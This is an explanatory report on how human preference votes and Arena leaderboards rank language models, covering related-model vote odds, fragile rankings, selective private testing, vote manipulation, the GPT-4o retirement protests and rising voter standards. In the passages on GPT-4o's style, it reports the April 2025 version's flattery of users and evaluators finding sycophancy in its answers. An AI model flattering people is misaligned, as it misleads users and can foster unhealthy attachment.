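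Suppose 80% of users are high-income and each loses one unit of benefit by reading about the grants, while each low-income user gains 50. Mentioning the grants then has an average benefit of 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 1 = 9.2 units, but only 20% of users prefer the answer that mentions them. If low-income users gained just one unit each, the average would be −0.6 and the preference rate would still be 20%. The votes are identical in both cases, so a developer cannot determine from them which case applies. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this limit holds in general, even with unlimited votes on every pair.

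The ranking matches the order of average benefit under some conditions, such as when people's differences behave like random noise with the same distribution for every option. Giving little weight to intense preferences can also be an advantage, since a small group with extreme tastes might otherwise decide what everyone gets.

The two groups in the three-model example disagree far more than the age groups in HUMAINE do, so large reversals of this kind are probably rare on real leaderboards. But a much smaller disagreement could reverse the order of models that are a few points apart.

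### Votes between related models

A single score also poorly predicts votes between two nearly identical models. The economist Gerard Debreu described the problem in 1960 using two recordings of the same piece of music. Listeners choose between one of these recordings and a different kind of music largely by taste, but when they choose between the two recordings, they compare the few details that differ. The better recording therefore wins more consistently than its general popularity would suggest.

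Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, looked for this effect in 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. They sorted pairs by how closely the models were related before looking at any votes, then added a multiplier k to the usual formula:

log-odds that A beats B = k × (a − b).

They set k to 1 for unrelated models. A k above 1 means votes between two models are more lopsided than the gap between their scores implies. At k = 1.37, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and one of 70% becomes 76%. The table shows their estimates from decisive votes, with 95% intervals for the larger dataset.

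| Relationship | k, 2023–24 votes | k, 2025 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 (1.20 to 1.76) | 1.24 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 (1.14 to 1.34) | 1.15 |
| Other models from one developer | 1.12 (1.01 to 1.19) | 1.17 |

For example, Meta released Llama 3 in a large version with 70 billion parameters and a small one with 8 billion. Their results against the same other models imply that the large one should win 60.3% of decisive votes between them, which is a lead of 73 points on Arena's scale. It actually won 64.7% of 7,797 such votes, a lead of 105 points.

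Voters also declared ties more often between related models. They pressed a tie button in 44% of comparisons between versions and 43% of those between sizes, compared with 35% for unrelated models. But when voters did choose between related models, they favoured the same model more consistently than they did between unrelated ones.

One possible explanation is that related models have the same quirks. Suppose a voter perceives each answer's quality as the model's score plus a random part that depends on, for example, the topic and the voter's taste. If the random parts each have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, their difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). When two models tend to please or annoy the same voters on the same prompts, ρ is high, so much of the randomness cancels out and the model with the higher score wins more of the votes. If unrelated models have a correlation of zero,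 k = 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47 between versions.

The wording of the answers gives some support to this explanation. In the 2025 data, pairs of models that worded their answers more alike had more lopsided votes, and the models' family explained little more once Bakshi and colleagues accounted for wording. In the older data, family still mattered after that adjustment. The researchers also can't tell whether the effect arises within each vote or because different voters like different families of models.

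The size of the result depends on how ties are counted. When Bakshi and colleagues counted each tie as half a win for each model, the multiplier for versions fell from 1.37 to 1.19. Timing seems less important. The multiplier was still 1.36 when they compared only votes from the same week, and it was 0.99 for unrelated models released within two weeks of each other.

The 2025 data, which Jung and colleagues also used, had only about a thirteenth as many votes as the older data, so its estimates are much less certain. Together, the three multipliers differ from 1 by more than chance would easily explain, but none is convincing alone. When the analysis uses the same minimum number of votes per pair as in the older data, the interval for versions runs from 0.97 to 2.37, which includes 1. Even the main estimate for versions depends on only 17 pairs from 12 families.

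Bakshi and colleagues also tested what happens when a near-copy of model A is added to a choice between models A and B. Because Arena shows only two answers at a time, they instead had four language models judge sets of two or three answers. Compared with adding an unrelated model of similar strength, adding the near-copy took more votes from A and raised B's odds against A by about 10%. But when the researchers compared choices on the same prompt, the shift was much smaller and could have been due to chance. Part of the effect may therefore come from related models doing well on the same prompts.

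Correcting the scores for family relationships does not change the leaderboard much. When Bakshi and colleagues did this, scores moved by 2.2 points on average and eight at most, and no two sizes or versions of a model swapped places. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, so the scores depend mostly on comparisons that the ordinary formula describes well.

### Comparing a new version with the old one

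A developer comparing a new version of a model with an old one needs to know how often users prefer each, and the ordinary formula gets this probability wrong for related models. In Bakshi and colleagues' tests on held-out votes, the predicted odds between related models were about 9% too close to even. The scores will therefore tend to understate how often users prefer the higher-scoring version, whether it is the new one or the old one.

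The developer can't just multiply by 1.37 to fix this. When Bakshi and colleagues applied multipliers from older votes to newer models, they could not show that the predicted win rates improved. The best multiplier for the newer models was about 1.1. With that multiplier, a 100-point lead means a win rate of 65.3% instead of 64.0%. A 20-point lead means 53.2% instead of 52.9%, so the error is too small to matter for two versions with nearly equal scores.

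Direct comparisons avoid the problem. Bakshi and colleagues simulated votes for 66 pairs of related models, each with a new model and an old one, and measured the typical error in estimates of how often the new model beats the old one. In one method, all the votes compared the new model with unrelated models, and the researchers inferred the win rate from the scores. In the other, every vote compared the new model with the old one.

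| Decisive votes | Error when inferred from scores | Error from direct votes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.8 points | 4.8 points |
| 300 | 3.9 points | 2.8 points |
| 1,000 | 3.0 points | 1.5 points |
| 3,000 | 2.7 points | 0.9 points |

About 260 direct votes were enough for a typical error of three percentage points. The other method's error never fell much below that, because more votes make the scores more precise but don't correct the formula. These simulations assumed multipliers as large as those in the older data, so they probably exaggerate the error for recent models. But direct votes are at least as informative even when the multiplier is 1.

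OpenAI's 70.2% preference rate for GPT-4 came from direct comparisons with GPT-3.5, so this error doesn't affect it. A developer that had only Arena scores for its two models would have to infer the preference rate from those scores. Arena could help by publishing the direct votes between versions next to their scores.

### How few votes can change first place

Removing just two of the 57,477 votes in a public set of Arena data changes which model comes first. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found this in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, where they looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. They used an approximation to find the most influential votes, then removed them and recalculated every score to check that the order changed. Their method can miss a smaller set.

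| Data | Votes removed | Total votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, human raters | 92 | 3,355 | 2.74% |

In the two votes in the first row, one of the leading models lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets like these have a large effect in the Bradley–Terry model because a vote's pull on a score equals the difference between the actual result and the predicted one. If the favourite has a 95% chance of winning, a win pulls its score up with a force of 0.05 and a loss pulls it down with a force of 0.95, so one loss offsets 19 wins.

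A vote for the weaker model may be a misclick, but it may also be correct, because a weak model sometimes writes the better answer. An analyst who deleted every such vote would make the strong models look stronger than they are.

Huang and colleagues chose the two most damaging votes to remove, and removing two at random would almost never change the leader. Their result is better evidence that the top two models were practically tied than that the whole ranking was unreliable. Both models were versions of GPT-4, and direct votes between them would have been a better way to separate them.

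Arena's margins of error offer only partial protection. Huang and colleagues found models that held first place alone, even allowing for those margins, but lost that position when a small share of the votes was removed. Oyarhoseini and colleagues used a stricter test, in which the lower model had to overtake the higher one by more than both margins. This took about 13 times as many changes on average, but still less than 5% of the votes in several datasets. They also needed to remove five votes to change the Chatbot Arena leader, while Huang and colleagues needed to remove only two, so the minimum found depends on the search method.

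MT-Bench's ranking was much more robust than the others. Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert raters and carefully written questions may be the reason. It also covered only six models, and a wide gap between first and second place would make the top model hard to displace, whoever the judges were. Even in professional basketball, dropping 17 of 109,892 games was enough to change the top-ranked team.

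Two votes would rarely matter for a model that has been in Arena's main text ranking for months, but new models have far fewer votes. Gemini 4 Argon led the ranking in October 2026 with fewer than 5,000.

### The best of 27 variants

A developer can also gain points by testing several versions of a model privately and publishing only the one with the highest score. Singh and colleagues sampled Arena's comparisons between January and March 2025 and identified 27 unreleased models from Meta and ten from Google, but none from university laboratories. Meta's tests came just before it released Llama 4, whose Arena entry was not the model that people could download. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which has its own models on Arena.

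If all 27 variants are equally good, their measured scores will still differ by chance, and the developer will pick the highest. If Φ(x) is the chance that one score is less than x standard errors above the true value, the chance that all 27 are below that level is Φ(x)²⁷. This equals 50% when Φ(x) is about 0.975, so the median of the highest score is about 1.95 standard errors above the true value. Its average is slightly higher, so the developer gains about two standard errors without improving the model.

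The margin of error that Arena shows beside a score is about two standard errors. With about 1,000 votes, that margin is about 19 points, so if 27 equally good variants each had that many votes, the winner's score would be about 19 points too high.

This advantage fades once people vote on the released model. If the luckiest variant has 1,000 votes from private testing and then gets 9,000 new ones, the expected error falls from 19 points to about two. A score based only on the new votes would not have this error, but the launch-day ranking may already have been in the news before those votes came in.

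Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B on Arena. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The margins of error on most of these scores were about 20 points or more, so chance easily explains the 17-point gap between the identical copies. The 38-point gap between the different versions probably reflects some real difference as well as chance.

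They also simulated larger numbers of variants. The paper's text reports a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, while a summary in it reports about 100 points from testing ten. The gain depends heavily on how much the simulated scores vary. On average, the best of 20 scores is 1.87 standard deviations above the mean and the best of ten is 1.54 above it, so these gains require standard deviations of about 27 and 65 points, respectively.

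In a public reply, Arena objected that Singh and colleagues had chosen this variation arbitrarily. Arena estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes arrive. That estimate is plausible if the variants are equally good. The highest score among 50 such variants is on average 2.25 standard errors too high, so an 11-point effect implies a standard error of about five points. Arena's published margins suggest roughly the same standard error for a model with 3,000 votes.

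Arena also said that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. This is partly right. If the variants' true scores and the measurement error both have a standard deviation of ten points, the top scorer among 27 variants will appear about 28 points above average, and about half of that gain will be luck. The real gain still favours developers that test many variants, and it means only that the chosen variant suits Arena's voters and prompts better than the others.

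The two sides also disagreed about fairness. Singh and colleagues called private testing an undisclosed privilege of a few companies. Arena replied that it had published its policy in March 2024, that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that in 2025 it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models, more than it had for OpenAI or xAI. But in the same reply Arena promised that a future policy would say explicitly that all developers could test several variants, which suggests that the existing rules were unclear on this.

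Each privately tested variant also collects prompts from Arena's users, which is another benefit that new votes don't remove. When Singh and colleagues went from one variant to three, their share of the site's prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training data from 0% to 70%, and its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't show how much the model would have gained with human voters.

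Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every variant's score and to limit how many variants a developer could test at once, for example to three. Arena adopted neither proposal in full. Its current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still let developers test several variants in private and withdraw a model during testing, although Arena at first marks a newly released model's score as preliminary. Under a policy that Arena (2026) updated in April, developers that announce a score before release must confirm in writing that the public model will be identical to the one they tested. If it differs, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. This rule addresses the problem that arose with Llama 4, but developers can still choose the luckiest variant.

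### Deliberate distortion

People can also distort a ranking on purpose. Fleisig and colleagues tested this on more than 100,000 public Arena votes and found several weaknesses that someone could exploit to raise a chosen model by as many as 45 places. The Bradley–Terry model ranks by the Borda count, so it has weaknesses that voting researchers have long known about. These affect any open ranking that uses Bradley–Terry, even if its operators are honest and careful. The experiments used stored data, so they show that such distortion is possible, not that it has happened on the live site.

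Fleisig and colleagues propose a defence against each weakness they found. Earlier research cited by Huang and colleagues recommends verifying voters' identities, limiting how quickly they can vote, and looking for malicious voting patterns. These measures are a problem for a site that depends on casual visitors, since some people will leave rather than log in. A developer that hires its own raters and chooses its own prompts is much less exposed to manipulation by outsiders, but readers have to trust the developer.

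## Why do some people stay with an older model?

A subscriber who asks for an older model by name may like its answers, but may also be used to it, pay less for it, have built work around it or feel attached to it. A rater who picks the older model's answer in a blind comparison is reacting to that answer. Someone who protests when a company withdraws a model might therefore still prefer its successor's answers in a blind test, and a rater who often picks the older model's answers may never notice that it has gone.

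Some people stay with an older model without choosing to. When GPT-5 came out, thezvi's *GPT-5s Are Alive* quoted a commentator who said that a surprising number of people were stuck on GPT-4o because they did not know which of ChatGPT's confusingly named models were better. Usage figures would count these people as GPT-4o users even if they had never compared it with another model.

Companies often have to retest their instructions when they switch models, which gives them a practical reason to stay with an older one. A firm may have hundreds of these instructions, and some may stop working even if the new model is better. According to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, customers whose workflows rely on an older model can keep using some older models for a limited period.

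### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) reported that many users resented losing the older models. On user forums, people called GPT-5 cold, less creative and "robotic". OpenAI reversed the decision about 24 hours later, according to VentureBeat. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) noted that the reversal applied only to paying subscribers.

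OpenAI (2026) later said it had brought GPT-4o back after hearing from some Plus and Pro subscribers who wanted more time to move work such as brainstorming to another model, and who preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. OpenAI said this feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. The announcement set off a second round of protests, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) attributed partly to the newer model's colder personality, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the removal.

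The 0.1% figure understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could choose it. APH Networks' *OpenAI Kills GPT-4o, the Model That Praised Everyone to a Fault* quotes a PCMag article pointing out that free users could not. If, hypothetically, 5% of ChatGPT's users were paying subscribers, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers. A daily figure also misses people who used GPT-4o once or twice a week. Even so, 2% would be a small share, given that subscribers had six months to switch back.

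The campaign to save GPT-4o continued after its retirement. In October 2026, ITHome's *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reported 23,930 signatures on a petition to keep the model. Some campaigners now wanted OpenAI to publish its weights so that others could run it, but a petition for this had only 472 signatures. Developers could still use some versions through the API, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the date GPT-4o leaves the API.

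### Blind votes on GPT-4o and GPT-5

The protesters knew which model they were defending. In a study it funded itself, Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations and training data to AI developers, tested whether people would prefer GPT-4o without knowing its name. It paid 490 vetted evaluators to have 850 conversations on subjects that bring out a model's personality, such as life advice, venting and casual chat. The evaluators wrote their own prompts and saw answers from both models under random labels.

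The evaluators preferred GPT-4o in 48% of the conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, and called the other 9% ties. Excluding ties, GPT-4o won 52.7% of about 774 votes. The margin of error is 3.5 points, so chance could account for GPT-4o's lead, although Surge AI calls it a clear preference in its conclusion. The test also left out science and advanced reasoning, which probably helped GPT-4o.

The evaluators' detailed ratings partly support both sides of the dispute. The evaluators marked more than half of each model's answers as robotic, though GPT-4o did better than GPT-5. They found some sycophancy in 9% of GPT-4o's answers and 2% of GPT-5's. One evaluator said that talking to GPT-4o felt like talking to a friend, while another objected to being praised by it for merely thinking about doing something.

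An anonymous developer also built a public website for blind tests of the two models. Visitors judged 5, 10 or 20 pairs of answers and then learned which model they had chosen more often. VentureBeat reported that a slight majority of those who posted their results on social media had preferred GPT-5. This is weak evidence because the developer advertised the site on X and the result includes only people who chose to share their scores.

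The developer told both models to write short answers without formatting, because visitors could otherwise recognise them too easily. A devoted user who recognised GPT-4o by its emoji, for example, would not be taking a blind test. The instruction makes the test fairer, but it may also remove part of what GPT-4o's admirers liked.

Visitors to LMArena slightly favoured GPT-4o over the chat version of GPT-5 when they asked about images. In LMArena's October 2025 vision ranking, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o scored 1,234 points, from 14,069 votes, and the chat version of GPT-5 scored 1,212, from 35,271 votes. The 22-point gap implies that GPT-4o would win 53.2% of comparisons between the two.

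The models were close to even in all of these tests, so the protesters did not represent a large majority that preferred GPT-4o's answers. But an even split can include people who nearly always prefer the same model. A blind chat also can't reproduce the months of shared history that some users said they valued.

A more direct test would be to recruit people who had asked for GPT-4o back and have each judge a few dozen blind pairs. If they chose GPT-4o about half the time, its answers alone could hardly explain their loyalty. If they chose it 80% of the time, they would be responding to something in the answers, even if other people did not value it.

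### What the keep4o protesters wrote

Many protesters posted on X under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts, written between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post. Emotional attachment to GPT-4o appeared in 402 posts (about 27%), and about 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. In total, 501 posts mentioned at least one of these, and about 6% of all posts mentioned both.

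Some people described GPT-4o as a friend with a personality that no other model had. Others had spent a long time learning how to get good results from it, and one creative professional called its sudden removal a huge blow to business. For that person, a new model would have to be good enough to justify the time spent learning to use it.

People also objected to having no choice. Posts that mentioned losing the ability to choose were nearly twice as likely as others to include demands about users' rights (27.7% vs. 14.9%), but were not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal. A user can therefore object to a forced change without believing the old model's answers were better.

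Wu studied a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and collected 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. The language model GPT-4o mini sorted the posts into categories that Wu had defined. It labeled 22,879 posts as giving an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o. The table shows how often the main reasons appeared, with up to two counted per post.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
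|---|---|
| Trust or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Conversational style or quality of answers | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Public value and social ethics | 25.2% |
| Personalised help and shared working history | 11.4% |

A blind vote could reflect the style and quality of an answer, but not a user's relationship with a model, their history of working with it, or their complaint about unfair treatment.

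Attachment to GPT-4o seems to have been more common in Japanese posts than in English ones. In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) collected 150 posts from the first 48 hours after the model's removal and found attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Only six of the 150 mainly compared the models' functions or performance. Naito classified the posts with the help of GPT-5, and the sample was small and drawn from a few search terms, so it may not represent either language well.

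These studies describe people who felt strongly enough to post, and the accounts in Wu's study averaged almost ten posts each. Someone who kept GPT-4o out of habit, or because it was cheaper for their software, had little reason to write about it. So we can't infer from the posts how common each motive was among all GPT-4o users.

### A strong preference counts as one vote

A few people with very strong preferences barely change a preference rate. Suppose a new model wins 70% of votes from most people, but one voter in 1,000 always chooses the old model. The new model's overall rate is

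0.999 × 70% + 0.001 × 0% = 69.93%.

A vote for the older model would count the same whether the voter mildly disliked the new one or had lost the tool they used to run a business. A small percentage of users can also be a lot of people, since 0.1% of 100 million is 100,000.

Asking raters how much better an answer is gives more information than asking only which one is better, but raters may use the scale differently. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) points out that an answer scored five out of five is not necessarily five times as good as one scored one. It proposes asking how much people would pay to get one answer instead of the other, because amounts of money can be added and compared.

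Suppose 999 people would each pay 10 cents a month to have the new model instead of the old one, and one person would pay $150 a month to keep the old model. The new model would win 99.9% of the votes, but its supporters would together pay only $99.90 a month, which is less than the one person would pay to keep the old model.

Willingness to pay is also an imperfect measure, because a wealthy user can offer $150 more easily than a student who needs the model just as much, and people may exaggerate if they don't have to pay. A strong preference for a model also doesn't show that it is good for the user. People may become attached to a model because it flatters them, as the April 2025 version of GPT-4o did.

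A company that can offer both models doesn't have to decide whose preference matters more. It can use the vote to help choose the default and let the few who want the old model select it. Whether to withdraw the old model also depends on things like the cost of running it, its safety and how hard it would be for its users to switch. OpenAI said retiring GPT-4o would let it focus on the models most people used.

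### Harsher votes on unchanged models

While GPT-4o was still available, some users complained that it had gotten worse. About 8% of the posts that Wu could interpret were mainly about OpenAI's changes to settings, safety systems or conversation routing, and these posts often described a less capable or more rigid model. Users make similar complaints about most popular chatbots. Sometimes the model has changed, but people may also have come to expect more from it.

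Chen and colleagues tested the second explanation with 1,260,967 blind votes that Arena visitors cast on pairs of frozen models between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024, which accounts for 92% of the votes, it rose by 1.91 points a month.

Voters' choices between the two answers were much steadier. In 2024 the stronger model's share of decisive votes changed by an estimated 0.00 points a month, with a margin of error that allows for a total change of up to 1.9 points in either direction over the period. The share had fallen in mid-2023, when there were few votes on a small set of early models, but it was fairly stable from December.

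A product that hasn't changed can therefore look worse. Suppose a voter scores an answer 60 out of 100 and accepts anything above 50. A year later, after using better models, the voter still scores the answer 60 but rejects it, because they now accept only answers above 65. They would still prefer it to an answer they score 55, because that choice depends on the difference between the answers and not on the standard for accepting them.

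Rising standards can still affect relative votes indirectly by changing which comparisons end in a choice. If voters started rejecting both answers mainly where the stronger model had a clear advantage, its share of the remaining votes would fall. The 2024 data suggest this did not happen much.

This stability appears only among votes that pick a winner. If a developer reports wins as a share of all votes, its model's figure will fall when a larger share of votes are "both are bad", even if voters who pick a winner choose the model as often as before.

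### Did the voters change?

An unchanged pair of models could receive harsher votes because people asked harder questions, companies ran the models with different settings, or Arena changed its website. Chen and colleagues tested each possibility by repeating their analysis on different sets of votes.

| Votes or adjustment used | Monthly rise in "both are bad" |
|---|---|
| All votes on frozen pairs | 1.71 points |
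| Adjusted for prompt content and conversation | 1.57 |
| Easy English prompts with a single exchange | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models only | 1.41 |
| Models with fixed open weights only | 2.12 |
| Models with stable answer lengths only | 1.16 |
| Changes between updates to the voting page | 1.03 |
| Same voter over at least a month | 1.90 |
| Same voter judging the same pair again | 2.30 |
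| Each voter's first recorded vote | 1.25 |

Harder prompts do not seem to explain much of the rise. It remained when the researchers adjusted for language, code, mathematics and seven measures of difficulty, and when they looked only at easy prompts. But the public data did not include the text of the prompts, so the researchers could not compare votes on identical ones.

A company can change a frozen model's behaviour without changing the model itself, for example by adding hidden instructions or limiting the length of its answers. Because such changes often affect answer length, Chen and colleagues checked models whose answer lengths had stayed stable and found a smaller but still clear rise. This check could have missed a change that altered the quality of answers but not their length.

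They tested the effect of the website using records of 56 changes to the code for Arena's voting page. The rise continued between these changes, so no single redesign can explain it. The records show when programmers changed the code, which may not be exactly when visitors saw the new page.

The rise also appeared within individual voters. Among 24,508 identifiers that appeared over at least a month, votes from the same identifier became harsher by 1.90 points a month. For the 1,292 identifiers with votes on the same pair of models more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points a month. People who started voting later were also harsher from their first recorded vote, so experience on Arena cannot be the only cause.

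However, these identifiers come from network addresses, so one identifier can cover several people. Newcomers tended to be harsher, so part of the apparent change within voters could come from a new voter replacing an earlier one at the same address. This problem affects the evidence that individuals became harsher, but not the overall rise for frozen pairs, which does not depend on the identifiers.

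The votes also can't show whether people had raised their standards or become better at spotting mistakes, since either would make them reject more answers. Chen and colleagues suggest that better models elsewhere raised expectations, but the models on Arena improved so steadily that the researchers could not separate the effect of better models from that of anything else that changed over the same months.

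The data end in August 2024, before GPT-5 and the other current models existed. Expectations may have kept rising since then, or levelled off.

### Correcting for rising standards

A developer can use frozen models to measure how much voters' standards have changed. Suppose the share of "both are bad" votes in comparisons involving its chatbot rises from 14% to 22% over six months. If the share rises by seven points in comparisons between other, frozen models during the same months, only the remaining one-point rise might be due to the chatbot.

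This correction works only if the developer compares the same pairs in both periods. Otherwise, adding a weak model to the reference group could raise the share of rejected answers even if voters had not changed. The reference comparisons also need to exclude the chatbot, so that a real decline in its quality does not affect the correction.

Chen and colleagues tried the method on 18 frozen models with many votes. For 17 of them, the share of "both are bad" votes rose significantly, so someone tracking each model separately might have concluded that all 17 had deteriorated. The average rise was 1.40 points a month. After the researchers subtracted the change measured on pairs that didn't include the model, the average rise was 0.19 points. Three models still had a significant rise, and one had a significant fall.

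Frozen models still receive new prompts each month, so the correction can miss a change in what people ask about one particular model. A stricter method is to show the same saved prompts and answers to new voters each month. Any change in the votes would then have to come from the voters or the way the site presents the answers.

The uncorrected figure is still useful. If people now need a chatbot to do more, they really are less satisfied with one that hasn't improved. A developer should use the uncorrected figure to see whether customers are happy and the corrected one to see whether the product has changed.

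### When the model does change

Rising standards can't explain every complaint. In a 2024 article, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared two versions of ChatGPT's underlying model, released three months apart in 2023, and found large differences in how they handled some tasks. Users often receive such updates under the same name. The study of Arena votes excluded 23 model names that could refer to a changing model, so it does not show whether complaints about those models were justified.

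GPT-4o's users had particular reason to suspect a change. In September 2025, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model during conversations on sensitive or emotional topics, even when the user had selected GPT-4o. Users who noticed a sudden change of tone in such a conversation may have been talking to a different model.

A new model can also be better in one respect and worse in another. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) compared GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini in 14 scripted conversations about mental health and companionship, each run five times per model. A language model scored each of the 2,100 answers out of 10. The table shows the average scores for the oldest and newest models.

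| Quality | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding harmful advice | 9.70 | 9.28 |

The difference in empathy was small enough to be due to chance, but the other two differences were not. In a conversation with a minor about self-harm, GPT-4o averaged 3.6 for recognising the crisis in the early exchanges, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. But in a conversation about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for avoiding harmful advice and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64.

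These results do not prove that users were wrong to find GPT-5 cold. Keeman and Keeman tested the small version of the model, used their own company's scoring system and did not ask the people who had complained. All the models scored close to nine for empathy, which left little room for a difference to appear. A model can acknowledge someone's feelings in every answer and still sound less friendly than an older one.

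A developer can test whether an update has made a model worse by giving the old and new versions the same prompts and having people judge the answers blind in the same week. Any rise in the judges' standards would then affect both versions. Where answers can be checked, the developer can also compare how many each version gets right.

Outsiders can no longer run this test on the last version of GPT-4o that ChatGPT used. OpenAI removed it from the API on 17 February 2026, and the most recent dated version Wu found there was from November 2024.
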